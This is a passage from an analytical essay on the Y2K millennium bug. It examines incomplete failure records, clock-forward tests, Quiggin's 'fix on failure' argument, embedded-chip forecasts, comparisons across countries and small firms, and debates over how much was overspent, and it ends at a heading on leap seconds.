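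### Why the record is incomplete

The Senate committee finished its list in February, three months before the Sheffield laboratory found its error, so that error is not on it. Many other failures are missing because nobody had a reason to report them. A company could fix a fault without telling anyone, and admitting to it risked embarrassment for no gain.

Governments also disclosed little. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Norway and Britain, although reliable news services had reported many in these countries. The Senate appendix cites surveys in which about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures. That must be thousands of firms, but the appendix has only eight other entries for Britain.

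The American reporting system deliberately left out small failures. The government's Information Coordination Center assumed that each sector was working normally and asked for reports only of incidents that might change this. Umpleby explains that the center set a threshold for "reportable failures" to avoid being overwhelmed by minor reports. Staff fixed most faults so quickly that very few reached the threshold. The 80% of failures that Umpleby calls insignificant must therefore come from a wider count than the official one.

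Some failures had no noticeable effect on customers. Many organisations had shut down equipment for New Year's Eve, and according to one report at the conference, electricity use was only a third of normal. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had plenty of spare capacity to cover for it.

The list also contains failures that may have had nothing to do with dates, such as a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a broken boiler pump that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heating. Power cuts and pump failures happen every winter, and with so many people watching for trouble, some were bound to be listed. South Korea appears twice, under two names, and both entries include a loss of heating in a block of flats. Counting the entries would therefore not give a reliable failure rate, and the list can't be used to tell whether the repairs are the reason so little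 went wrong.

### Failures before and after midnight

A program with a Y2K fault goes wrong when it first has to handle a date in 2000, which can be years before or months after 1 January. In the 1990s, for example, an insurer sent renewal notices for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Security passes and library cards with expiry dates after 1999 also caused early problems.

In late December 1999, some card terminals in British shops began rejecting valid cards. The terminals, made by the electronics company Racal and supplied to retailers by the bank HSBC, were programmed to look four working days ahead when they processed a payment, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. According to a news report that Thomas quotes, the delays affected thousands of retailers, who claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

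Other programs run only at the end of a month, a quarter or a year, so their faults could stay hidden well into 2000. The research firm Gartner expected problems to peak in the middle of that year and some to last into 2003. A Gartner chart in the Senate committee's report shows failures starting before 1998, with only a portion of them at the rollover, and marks a spike for embedded systems. It is hard to say how accurate this forecast was, because so few firms reported their failures.

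A fleet of high-speed trains in Norway would not start at New Year 2001, according to *Millennium bug*, an article in the British education magazine Tes. The trains had run for a year since the rollover, so they probably had some other date fault.

The leap day, 29 February 2000, was another possible shared trigger. Some of the faulty controllers Kraft had found in testing had leap-day problems, and the network equipment maker Cisco had warned customers about its routers. The Senate committee published its final report on the leap day itself, so it could only predict the effects. It expected minor nuisances and noted that organisations generally knew about the leap-year problem and were preparing for it.

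So only part of the Y2K problem fitted the popular picture of computers everywhere failing at midnight. Equipment that constantly uses the current date, such as the wind-shear systems, could fail that way. Business programs first handled dates in 2000 at different times, depending on what they did.

This made the failures much easier to handle. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 300 date failures on one day kept a repair crew busy for about a month. Spread evenly over 100 days, those failures would add only three a day to the usual ten, and a crew that can make 20 repairs a day would keep up.

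A fault that produces believable wrong answers can go unnoticed long after people stop looking for it. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. The Sheffield laboratory kept sending out wrong results for another 12 weeks.

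## Did the repairs prevent serious failures where they were made?

The people who ran Y2K repairs believe the repairs prevented serious failures. Their main evidence is that many systems stopped working when testers set the clocks forward. In *Y2K*, an Irish Times article published ten years later, Smith quotes de Jager as saying that organisations paid for repairs because they had tested their systems with 00 dates and watched them stop, not because somebody had told them there was a problem.

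Thomas writes that programmers corrected thousands of errors before 2000, and calls Y2K a near miss. He admits that suppliers, consultants and headline seekers somewhat exaggerated the threat.

Robin Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned for early repairs. In *Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky*, an article from early 2000, Guenier compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down. Guenier adds that insurers, who judge risks for a living, refused to cover Y2K except on near-impossible terms. But a premium can still be too high for the risk, and Guenier concedes that companies perhaps did spend too much.

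John Koskinen, who led the American Y2K effort, said in January 2000 that the government had never expected a catastrophe. It had predicted no failures on a national scale and only scattered outages in the United States, which some people regarded as a minority view (USINFO, 2000). The outcome was close to this forecast, but the forecast took the progress of repairs into account, so its accuracy doesn't show what would have happened without them.

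The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the effort justified because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that doing less was too risky. That was a good reason to fund the repairs at the time, but it doesn't show how much damage they prevented.

### What happened when testers set the clocks forward

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped working, and no one could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have calculated staff pay. Thomas quotes this account from Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton.

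A similar fault occurred on the real date. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) mentions a building whose security system stuck open until technicians turned back its clocks. Chrysler could probably have turned back its clocks too and opened its plant within hours. Doors that lock people in are more dangerous than doors that let everyone through, but mainly if a fire starts before someone gets them open.

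Other car makers had similar results in 1998. When General Motors visited its suppliers and changed the date, some security gates would not open and some robots did not work. At Ford's Windsor plant, engines moved down the line on metal pallets, each with a microchip that recorded the date. When the simulated year changed, the chips signalled that every pallet in the plant needed repair. A false signal like this doesn't damage an engine, but it could hold up production until somebody realizes it is false. The manager of Ford's Y2K supply office told WardsAuto that the company was seeing "minor instances" and did not use words like catastrophe.

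Kraft's test is more useful than most because the company also counted the equipment that passed. Only about three of its 832 industrial controllers had a problem with the year 2000, but Kraft treated all 832 as critical because it has to destroy any food it can't be sure was properly cooked. The faulty controllers could have stopped some production lines and spoiled the food on them. Kraft would have lost money, but could probably have restarted the lines once engineers corrected the programs.

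In mid-1998, according to Thomas, a utility set the computers of a Swedish reactor to 1 January 2000, and they failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas's only source is a web page, and he names neither the utility nor the reactor. If the story is true, the reactor went into a safe state, and the same fault in 2000 would mainly have meant lost electricity. The effects could have been much worse if several reactors had used the same computers, because the grid would have lost them all on one winter night.

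A utility could run this kind of test without risking its supply. In April 1999 Tokyo Electric set the clocks forward at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa during a scheduled annual break. Europhysics News (1999) describes the reactor there as the first in Japan to rely only on digital systems for control and safety.

Waugh (1998), in *Bug threat to defence*, reported that the Rapier missile, the British Army's main low-level air defence system, had failed its year-2000 test with a fault that disabled it completely. A crew might have found the fault during a peacetime exercise and lost only time, but leaving it until it appeared in use would have been dangerous, because a repair that took a few hours would have come too late during an air attack.

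The best evidence that repairs prevented a widespread failure comes from card terminals, because the fault was common and ordinary purchases would have triggered it. About 10% of Visa's terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. A newspaper report quoted by Thomas puts the number affected at 1.3 million outlets worldwide. Visa kept the faulty terminals working by asking banks to stop issuing cards with 00 as the expiry year, but this could not continue through 1999, when almost any new card would have to expire in 2000 or later. Shops could have taken cash or written out card slips by hand, so most of the harm would have been lost sales and long queues.

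Some of Thomas's other examples have weaker support. He says the US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose steering control, but his source is the same web page he cites for the Swedish reactor. He reports that BP Exploration thought one error on its oil platforms justified its whole Y2K programme. He heard this from his own consultants, who had found the error, and he doesn't explain what the error would have done.

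These examples are also one-sided, because a test in which midnight passes normally is rarely newsworthy. Michael De Coursey, who was responsible for checking 14,000 pieces of medical equipment for Auckland Healthcare in New Zealand, told the NZ Herald that he had found none that threatened patients. Staff put bright labels on the equipment that failed its tests, usually with instructions to reset the date.

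### Could organisations have waited until something broke?

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the scale of the threat before 2000. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that most organisations should have left possible faults alone until they caused trouble, an approach called "fix on failure".

One of Quiggin's reasons is that critical systems already had other safeguards. Designers knew that software was unreliable, so they added independent controls and made equipment fail safely. Level crossing barriers, for example, drop when the power goes off. Date errors were also routine. Programs must have produced wrong dates every leap year since the 1960s, but staff had repaired them or worked by hand for a while, and the public had heard nothing about it. A competent designer would therefore not let anything vital depend on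 a date.

Engineers' findings in the electricity industry fit this argument quite well. Before the rollover, a contributor to Machine Design wrote that the industry had problems with monitoring and secondary equipment but few in critical systems. The failures on the day were similar. UPI reported that when Amtrak's headquarters lost the display that identified its trains, staff monitored them manually. But organisations had repaired many of their critical systems by then, so the failures in 2000 are weaker evidence than the earlier inspections.

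But not every designer was careful. At Tiwai Point, the computers controlling a smelter depended on a count of days, and a backup of the same design would have stopped along with them.

Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. IndustryWeek's *Those Darn Date Digits* predicted that most date faults in factories would be subtle, such as a job that would not load or an instruction to destroy material that was supposedly 99 years old. An operator can override an absurd instruction. The Sheffield screening program's answers were believable, so nobody overrode them, although preventive work failed there too.

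Quiggin makes an exception for "a few mission-critical systems", so the two sides agree that organisations should have repaired some systems in advance but disagree about how many. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed, and Kraft classed all its controllers as critical. If every system that can stop work counts as critical, very few are left for fix on failure.

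A better test is how much harm a fault can do before somebody notices and repairs it. A wrong date on an invoice or in most internal reports can wait to be fixed, but a fault in a missile system, a medical screening program or a smelter can do serious harm even if the repair takes only half an hour.

### What a quiet 1999 could show

Quiggin also argues from what happened in 1999 that the best estimate for failures of critical systems in 2000 was zero, even if organisations did no further repairs. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, and the other 65%, about twice as many, on or after 1 January 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000.

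Zero may be the best estimate, but the expected number could be higher. If critical failures happen independently and three were expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5%. A quiet 1999 is therefore barely compatible with three expected failures in 1999 and 3 × 65/35, or between five and six, afterwards. Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) gives an earlier version of the forecast, with only 25% of failures before 2000. On that version, the expected number afterwards could be as high as nine. On either version, hundreds of critical failures would have been very unlikely.

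That calculation assumes that failures are independent, but failures with a shared trigger are not. If 200 plants use the same controller and it can't handle the year 2000, they may have no failures in 1999 and 200 at midnight. Andy Kyte, a research director at Gartner, told a conference that most faults in embedded systems would not appear until 2000, according to Tech Monitor. The programs that had to handle dates in 2000 early were mostly for planning and accounts, so their success was little evidence that a machine that reads only today's date would work.

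A lack of reported failures also doesn't mean nothing failed. Quiggin quotes the President's Council on surveys from before the rollover, in which over 70% of companies said they had had Y2K glitches. The public knew about almost none of them. A large power cut would have been hard to hide, so the surveys don't much weaken the claim about critical systems. They help Quiggin's case for fix on failure, because the companies had evidently repaired the faults without much trouble.

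Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Quiggin calls the evidence "clearly decisive by mid-1999", but Gartner expected failures to increase rapidly from the middle of that year, so much of the evidence was still to come. Many organisations had also repaired their most important systems by mid-1999, so a low number of failures that year couldn't show that those repairs had been unnecessary. This doesn't refute Quiggin's claim, which is about further repairs.

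Quiggin's inference is fairly strong for ordinary business software. By late 1999, organisations had good reason to think they could handle the remaining faults as they appeared, but they needed separate evidence for equipment with its own clock.

### Why the embedded-system forecasts were so wrong

According to the Senate committee, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had reduced the forecast to 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000.

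Some other early figures were even higher. A British government brochure cited by Thomas said that about 5% of embedded systems failed compliance tests, as did 50–80% of the more sophisticated ones. Respiratory Therapy's *Preparing for the Millennium* applied a failure rate of 7–8% to more than 70 billion embedded systems, which would mean about five billion faulty devices.

Kyte's forecasts suggest how this could happen. He divided the equipment by type:

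| Equipment | Share expected to have a date fault |
|---|---|
| Simple microcontrollers, as in washing machines | 0.001% |
| Processors that get the time from a clock elsewhere | under 0.25% |
| Processors with a clock on the same circuit board | 7% temporarily, 2% persistently |
| Large systems, as in factories and telephone networks | at least 35% |

Microcontrollers made up more than 80% of all chips, and few of them had a clock. Applying the fault rate for processors with clocks to every chip would therefore give far too high a figure. The 7–8% in Respiratory Therapy is close to Kyte's figure for temporary faults in processors with clocks, although the magazine attributes it only to "leading Year 2000 authorities".

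The Senate committee's two figures may not be comparable either. Its early forecast is close to Kyte's 2% for persistent faults in processors with clocks, and its final figure equals his rate for microcontrollers. The committee doesn't explain which chips either figure covers. If only one chip in 100 had its own clock, and 2% of those failed, those failures alone would bring the rate for all chips to 0.02%, 20 times the committee's final figure. In that case, either the final figure mainly covered simple chips, or Kyte's rates for the others were too high.

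Tests could also exaggerate the danger because a chip can contain a date function that the equipment never uses. North Shore City Council in New Zealand found that this was true of most of the chips at its sewage works. The Los Angeles Times (1998) had already explained that most equipment with embedded chips worked in cycles of hours, days or months, so the year made no difference. At Kraft, 4% of the controllers that used dates were faulty, but these were only 0.4% of all its controllers, so quoting the 4% without explaining what it covered would have made the problem look ten times bigger.

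Quiggin gives another reason to expect few failures. Changing a battery resets the clock, so a machine that needed the right date would already have failed when that happened. This is a good argument about machines that need the true date, but a reset clock normally shows a valid date, even if it is wrong. A machine can work well on a wrong date and still stop on one that its program can't process, as Comalco's smelter computers did.

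The failure rate matters a great deal for spending. The oil company with 40,000 microprocessors on its platforms would have 800 faulty ones at a rate of 2%, about 150 at Kraft's rate, and probably none at 0.001%. Industrial controllers were clearly more at risk than the final average suggests, so the sensible policy was to identify equipment with a working calendar and test that first.

Surveys could have helped narrow the search for Y2K problems. In one reported by Packaging World, 33% of packaging companies named PC-based controllers as a source of problems, about 22% named older programmable controllers, and 46% weren't sure. In June 1998 the construction company Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings that heating, ventilation and alarms might fail. By March 1999 a survey had found few building systems affected, according to a press release listed in *Will Your Community Be Ready for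 the Year 2000?* (1999).

Sorting equipment this way was difficult because the chips came from many manufacturers, and finding one faulty chip did not help engineers at North Shore recognise others like it. They replaced every chip that showed any sign of depending on a date, without knowing whether it would have failed. The research firm AMR thought repairs on the factory floor might cost at least half as much as those in a company's data centre, according to IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare*.

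Switching a machine off over the rollover was often cheaper than repairing it. Kyte said this was the best way to avoid trouble for 95% of embedded systems. The machine might still reject the date when it was switched back on, but the shutdown would prevent damage at midnight and give engineers time to deal with the fault.

### Was the last billion worth spending?

People who argue about whether Y2K repairs were "worth it" often mean different things. The whole programme may have saved much more than it cost, while the last part saved almost nothing. In an example with invented figures, a company divides its systems into five batches and can check and repair each for £1 million. The expected saving from each batch is the chance of a serious fault multiplied by the loss it would cause.

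| Batch | Chance of a serious fault | Loss if nobody repairs it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and safety systems | 50% | £40 million | £20 million |
| Production lines | 40% | £10 million | £4 million |
| Billing | 60% | £2 million | £1.2 million |
| Internal reports | 60% | £0.5 million | £0.3 million |
| Simple equipment | 1% | £10 million | £0.1 million |

If the company repairs everything, it spends £5 million and saves an expected £25.6 million, an average of about £5 for every £1 spent. But the last £1 million saves only £100,000. If the company stopped after billing, it would spend £3 million and save £25.2 million, leaving it £1.6 million better off than if it repaired everything.

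The answer also depends on what the managers know. Suppose they believed one of the early forecasts and thought the chance of a serious fault in the simple equipment was 20% instead of 1%. The expected saving would then be £2 million, and checking that batch would be reasonable. Spending that looks wasteful in hindsight may have been a sensible precaution in 1998, as the Senate committee argued. Once better test results arrived, the managers should have cancelled any work on that batch they hadn't started.

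This distinction makes some of the opposing claims compatible. The technology writer Robert X. Cringely told Smith that about half the money was probably wasted, but still thought the work had to be done. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, says that 99% of the money spent on repairs was probably well spent, because it went into fixing a real problem. If so, companies bought actual repairs, but each repair did not necessarily prevent more damage than it cost.

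Most of the software that programmers reviewed needed either no change or a simple work-around, according to CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*. The search wasn't a waste, since nobody knew in advance which programs were faulty. But a company that starts with its most important systems and finds fewer and fewer faults that matter should eventually stop searching. Guenier, who defended the spending, knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more.

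## Why did countries and firms that did little also come through?

If Y2K repairs prevented serious failures, countries and firms that made few repairs should have suffered more of them. Koskinen expected this. On 1 January he told reporters he was "pleasantly surprised" by how few problems there were worldwide, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*.

The countries and firms that did little about Y2K are the closest thing to a comparison group for judging the effect of preparation. But several countries with a reputation for doing nothing had done quite a lot.

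### What the unprepared countries actually did

Among rich countries, Italy had the worst reputation for Y2K preparation. According to Quiggin, its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The Irish Times' *Italians unfazed by forecasts of millennium bug Armageddon* mentions a Washington Post article that said only "divine providence" stood between Italy and chaos.

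After the quiet New Year, critics of the spending said the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reports Gartner's explanation that this was just the running cost of the co-ordination office and left out the billions that government departments and businesses had spent on testing, upgrades and replacements. Goodwin doesn't say how anyone arrived at that total. The insurer Unipol says it spent about 2 billion lire, or roughly €1 million, and tested its entire system with the date set to 2000. *Telecom Italia bills for 1900*, in The Irish Times, reports that Telecom Italia had upgraded all its software but still sent out a bill for the first two months of 1900.

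Quiggin writes that Italy repaired only its critical systems, which is close to the policy he recommends. Italy's experience therefore supports repairing critical systems and leaving the rest, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a country that repaired nothing.

Russia spent far less than Britain, according to Goodwin. It also started late. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the prime minister ordered the defence and atomic energy ministries to prepare in January 1999, and that Russia asked the United States and NATO for help with the computers controlling its nuclear weapons. So the most dangerous systems did get some attention. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, a comparison of the two countries, notes that the American press had mostly discussed disruption in both countries or in Russia alone, but neither happened.

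The evidence on South Korea is much weaker. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, asked his contacts in the late 1990s what other countries were doing. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), he recalls that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending over £100 million each, while similar ones in South Korea and the Czech Republic were "doing nothing". The Conversation also names South Korea as a country that did little, but neither source gives a spending figure for the country. Nearly every country had a serious national programme by June 1999, so Anderson's impression from a year or two earlier may not describe what Korean companies had done by the end of that year.

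Quiggin says Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. The best spending data are in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's final report (2000), which compares Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The adjusted figures range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

The Center says that countries more dependent on computers spent proportionately more. But the index already adjusts for the number of systems, so greater dependence can explain the gap only if Swedish systems were also more complex or more important. Cheaper tools for late starters could explain more of it. At 3 cents a line instead of $1–2, a country that started late could do the same work for about 1/70 to 1/30 of the early price. Bulgaria's figure is about 1/160 of Sweden's, so Bulgaria probably did less work as well.

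Koskinen said the United States had spent $100 billion and the rest of the world another $100 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets. Relative to computer assets, then, the United States spent roughly three times as much as the rest of the world.

The outcomes are uncertain too. According to the Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said the press had underreported problems overseas because people were embarrassed to talk about them. The worst of the reported nuclear incidents was also in Eastern Europe, in Ukraine. But no government could have hidden a long national power cut, so these countries probably did avoid disasters.

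### Small firms had the same suppliers as large ones

Small firms make a better comparison than whole countries because they shared laws, suppliers and a power grid with the large firms around them, but prepared much less. *Companies Make Final Y2K Plans* (Bekker, 1999) reports an IDC survey in 17 countries in which 81% of large organisations planned to have IT staff on hand at midnight, compared with 35% of small ones.

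The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and few reported a failure. The President's Council admitted it didn't know how many had had difficulties, since firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin quotes this passage and concludes that most small businesses had successfully used "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they fail.

Some small firms did suffer. The Senate committee's list includes a trucking company in Portland that couldn't open any of its accounts because it hadn't installed upgrades to its accounting software. Guenier argued that companies that did no Y2K work were simply lucky. Luck may explain why a particular company had no trouble, but it is a poor explanation for millions of them.

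### The Cambridge survey

Anderson, who sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, provides the most detailed evidence from an organisation made up of small units. The university had about 7,000 staff in more than 150 largely independent departments, institutes and colleges. Some treated patients or ran particle accelerators, while the colleges worked much like hotels. Anderson thought this variety made these units more informative than a random sample of the same size.

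In July 1998 Anderson presented a forecast to representatives of these units. He described it as fairly typical of what engineers working on Y2K then believed:

| Outcome | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption across Britain | 5% | Power cuts of more than 48 hours |
| Lesser but significant disruption | 15% | Local utilities fail in some areas |
| Disruption caused by failures abroad | 60% | A shortage of memory chips from the Far East |
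| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% | |

The 5% was only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it meant that the risk justified a contingency plan. The actual outcome was closest to the one he had given a 20% chance. One event can't show that the forecast was badly wrong, but he clearly put too much weight on failures abroad.

After the seminar, each unit listed its systems and identified the critical ones. Staff then tested these, or asked the supplier if testing was impossible or risky. The results came back in early 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson divided the others into five groups:

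| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| The system works once someone resets the date | Most of the faulty PCs, some pH meters |
| The users say the failure doesn't matter | A heart recorder that puts the wrong date on its tape |
| The fault affects only the researchers who built the equipment | Home-made scientific instruments |
| The system needs a patch, and the supplier provided one in time | NMR scanners and all the other major equipment with a fault |
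| No patch exists, so the university replaced the system | Radiation counters, two door-entry systems, three intruder alarms |

None of the systems in the last group would have caused a catastrophe even if staff had not discovered the fault until January. If an electronic door-entry system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The most worrying case was the central accounting system. Its replacement was running late, so staff patched the old one, but this left several departments with faulty systems of their own. Those departments could run one copy for old orders and another for new ones, or write cheques by hand.

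Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and called its effort "instructive rather than effective". Most of the work had gone into writing to suppliers, whose lawyers had drafted replies that promised almost nothing. He thought the average small business owner who ignored Y2K was behaving rationally.

That conclusion holds only if we leave out the systems that manufacturers had patched, including the NMR scanners, which would have failed without the patches. Cambridge needed to do little partly because its suppliers had done a lot, so the survey can't show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

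The departments also supplied the data themselves, sometimes unreliably. One department listed the same model of instrument on a single page as both compliant and awaiting a call from the manufacturer. Another asked for a new microwave oven. Anderson thought most errors exaggerated the problem. But a survey like this would miss a fault that users didn't know about. The Sheffield laboratory whose Down's syndrome screening went wrong, for example, would have reported that its program had passed its tests.

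The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. If 2% of similar units had a serious fault, and the faults were independent, the chance of finding none among 150 would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The survey is therefore barely compatible with a 2% rate, which would mean 460,000 firms if it applied to America's 23 million small businesses. The true rate could be higher still, because departments often own the same equipment and so their results are not fully independent.

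Large companies may have been at greater risk. Anderson had worked for a bank whose new accounting package used two-digit years. The security manager warned about this in the 1980s, but management refused to reconsider, and the bank later had to spend a great deal of money on repairs. In December 1999 Anderson still thought that a well-known British company might collapse because it had not fixed its central systems in time.

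### Why so little went wrong

One explanation is that forecasters expected far too many chips to fail, and they may also have exaggerated how much firms would suffer without computers. Anderson compares such forecasts with sales material for disaster recovery services, which claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon, but reportedly no firm went out of business.

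Another explanation is that unprepared countries and firms benefited from repairs that others had paid for. The Conversation argues that software companies distributed patches worldwide and so protected people who had not prepared. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that information was as useful as software. Early testers didn't know where in a power station or telephone exchange a date fault might be, but they found serious risks in only a small number of situations, so late starters could check those and skip the rest. The Senate committee also thinks that observers underestimated how much multinational companies did at their foreign sites and how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999.

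Quiggin replies that if engineers really had to check vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied on checks made in America. And if Italy could rely on them, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

The Center's account largely answers the point about individual checks, because owners of a controller can learn what to expect from someone else's test of the same model. It explains Australia less well. Somebody had to do the early testing, but once the results were public, the countries that had started early could also have stopped checking equipment that was almost certainly safe.

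Free riding also had limits. A patch protected only those who installed it, as the trucking company in Portland found. Those who did nothing benefited most when someone else operated the system they relied on, as with the telephone network, or when they bought new equipment that was already compliant.

A third possibility is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He also argues that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on old mainframes and software from the 1970s and 1980s. Old software was more likely to have the fault, but the damage also depends on how well people can manage without the computer, and that may have been easier in Russia or Bulgaria than in Sweden. The Senate committee admitted that little was known about how far other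 countries had automated their power and telephone systems.

Many late starters also avoided failures with temporary measures. According to the Senate committee, some countries started so late that they could only make contingency plans. Their utilities switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand, and this worked better than the committee had expected. Others set their clocks back. A machine set to 1972 was as safe at midnight as one with new software, but a count of repairs would leave out most of these measures.

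These explanations are compatible and probably apply to different systems. Cheap patches and shared information matter most for business software and expensive equipment. The low number of faults is probably enough to explain why simple devices came through.

### How much did the others overspend?

IDC used the comparison between countries to estimate that the world had wasted between $66 billion and $76 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks this down into $40–50 billion on repairs, $19.9 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff at New Year.

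Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* quotes John Gantz, who led IDC's work, as saying that the experience of Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam gave "a reasonably good fix" on what would have happened if richer countries had prepared less. Basil Logan, the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, told Barton of the NZ Herald that this logic was flawed because those countries depended much less on technology. His objection is serious for Vietnam. A comparison with Italy would have been more convincing, but only if IDC knew what Italy had spent.

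IDC put the total cost of Y2K at $320 billion and estimated that less than a quarter of it was wasted. Quiggin, another critic of the spending, thinks that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

Hoffman and King (2000), in *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, asked a dozen senior managers and IT professionals whether American companies had overspent, and got a resounding no. But people who have approved a large budget are unlikely to call it a waste a week later.

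### Why few people gained by doubting

Quiggin explains the spending by what managers stood to lose. A manager who argued for fix on failure would get little credit for saving money but could expect the blame for any breakdown, even one unrelated to Y2K. Ordering a full programme was safe, because if nothing failed, the programme would appear to have worked. In the earlier example with five batches of systems, checking the simple equipment costs the company £1 million and saves an expected £100,000, but the manager who approves it would probably never have to explain the loss.

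The threat of lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States. Jurors could easily understand Y2K, everyone knew about it in advance, and most software could be completely repaired. Quiggin thinks a company that skipped the repairs and then suffered a breakdown would almost certainly have lost in court. Overspending carried no such risk. Goodwin reports that some American businesses threatened to sue suppliers for selling them unnecessary repairs, but Quiggin says no such lawsuits followed.

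An anonymous IT manager told Computerworld that he was "promptly called on the carpet" for telling senior colleagues, 18 months before the rollover, that they were overspending. He went back to writing contingency plans.

Doubters in government had little more success. In a March 1999 submission, the Australian foreign ministry told the cabinet that up to half of the world's companies and governments might have at least one critical system fail. The Treasury called the submission "overly pessimistic", according to the Canberra Times's report on the cabinet papers. The Treasury expected only a small economic effect and could not see why the ministry rated Japan and Germany as high risks. The government still spent A$544 million on its preparations.

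The US Commerce Department was more optimistic. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published in November 1999, it expected firms in competitive markets to spend enough to avoid significant losses and accept the risk of some failures. This assumes that managers weigh costs as the firm's owners would, but Quiggin argues that they had personal reasons not to.

Quiggin is less convincing when he says that only English-speaking countries had large official programmes and public alarm, partly because their courts made lawsuits more of a threat. Sweden has the highest figure in the Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts cited by the Senate committee believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States. Fear of blame could have influenced managers in all these countries, but fear of American-style lawsuits probably can't explain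 Swedish spending.

### The missing evaluation

Governments had little reason to find out afterwards whether they had spent too much. Quiggin says the official Australian report was 17 pages long and made no attempt to compare costs with benefits. In the United States, a House subcommittee decided that the federal government's $8 billion had not been wasted. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), the subcommittee took the large sums that companies had spent as a sign that the money was needed, without investigating whether it was. That argument fails if companies were overspending too.

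In 2009 Slate wrote that no government, private or academic body had since examined the question. The National Research Council also found little objective analysis after the event, but cited one exception, a 2006 article about American companies.

Mark Anderson, Rajiv Banker and Sury Ravindran published a series of studies of firms in the Fortune 1000, a list of America's largest companies. *The new productivity paradox* estimated that, as of 31 March 1999, each dollar of Y2K spending was associated with about $60 of extra stock market value. Their 2006 article, *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, also found that company value rose on average with Y2K spending.

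The spending itself probably didn't cause the increase, because a company could then have added $600 million to its value by spending $10 million. More likely, companies with good prospects also spent more on computers. The researchers' explanation is that many companies used Y2K as an opportunity to replace old systems, which put them in a better position to do business online. But a company could have got that benefit by buying new systems without a date problem. The March 1999 estimate also predates the rollover by nine months, so it can't show whether repairs prevented failures.

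To settle the question, researchers would have needed records of similar systems, some repaired and some not, showing what each repair cost, whether the system failed, how long it was down and what the failure cost. Spending totals alone aren't enough. Fox Business's *Y2K: The good, the bad and the crazy* reports that IDC calculated in 2006 that Americans had spent $13 billion on fixing minor problems in 2000 and 2001, but that figure doesn't separate systems that had already been repaired from those that hadn't.

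Anderson knew of a water company near Cambridge that was spending about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1% of that. An auditor could have compared their equipment in 1999 and their failures in 2000. Companies could also have deliberately left some equipment unrepaired where a failure would do no harm, and recorded what happened. If 300 machines of one type had run without a serious failure, they could have been fairly confident that the rate of serious failures for that type was below 1%.

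### Quiggin's view 25 years later

In a blog post 25 years after Y2K, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that the dispute would never be resolved. He still thought fix on failure would have been right for most systems, and he told a reader that the smooth GPS rollover of August 1999 had supported his case. He also wrote that the American report had concluded that fix on failure was right for small businesses. The passage he quoted from the report in 2005 doesn't go that far, and in 2005 he presented that conclusion as his own inference.

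Several programmers objected in the comments. One had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s and found faults that would have affected a company testing millions of patients in Queensland. If all the blood-testing instruments had failed together, samples would have spoiled while urgent tests piled up.

Quiggin replied that this confirmed his point. He agreed that Y2K was "a big deal" for programmers in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and that the repairs were a success. But he had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no such systems, and its staff had been told to check even the microwave ovens.

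## Why did leap seconds stop systems that had months of warning?

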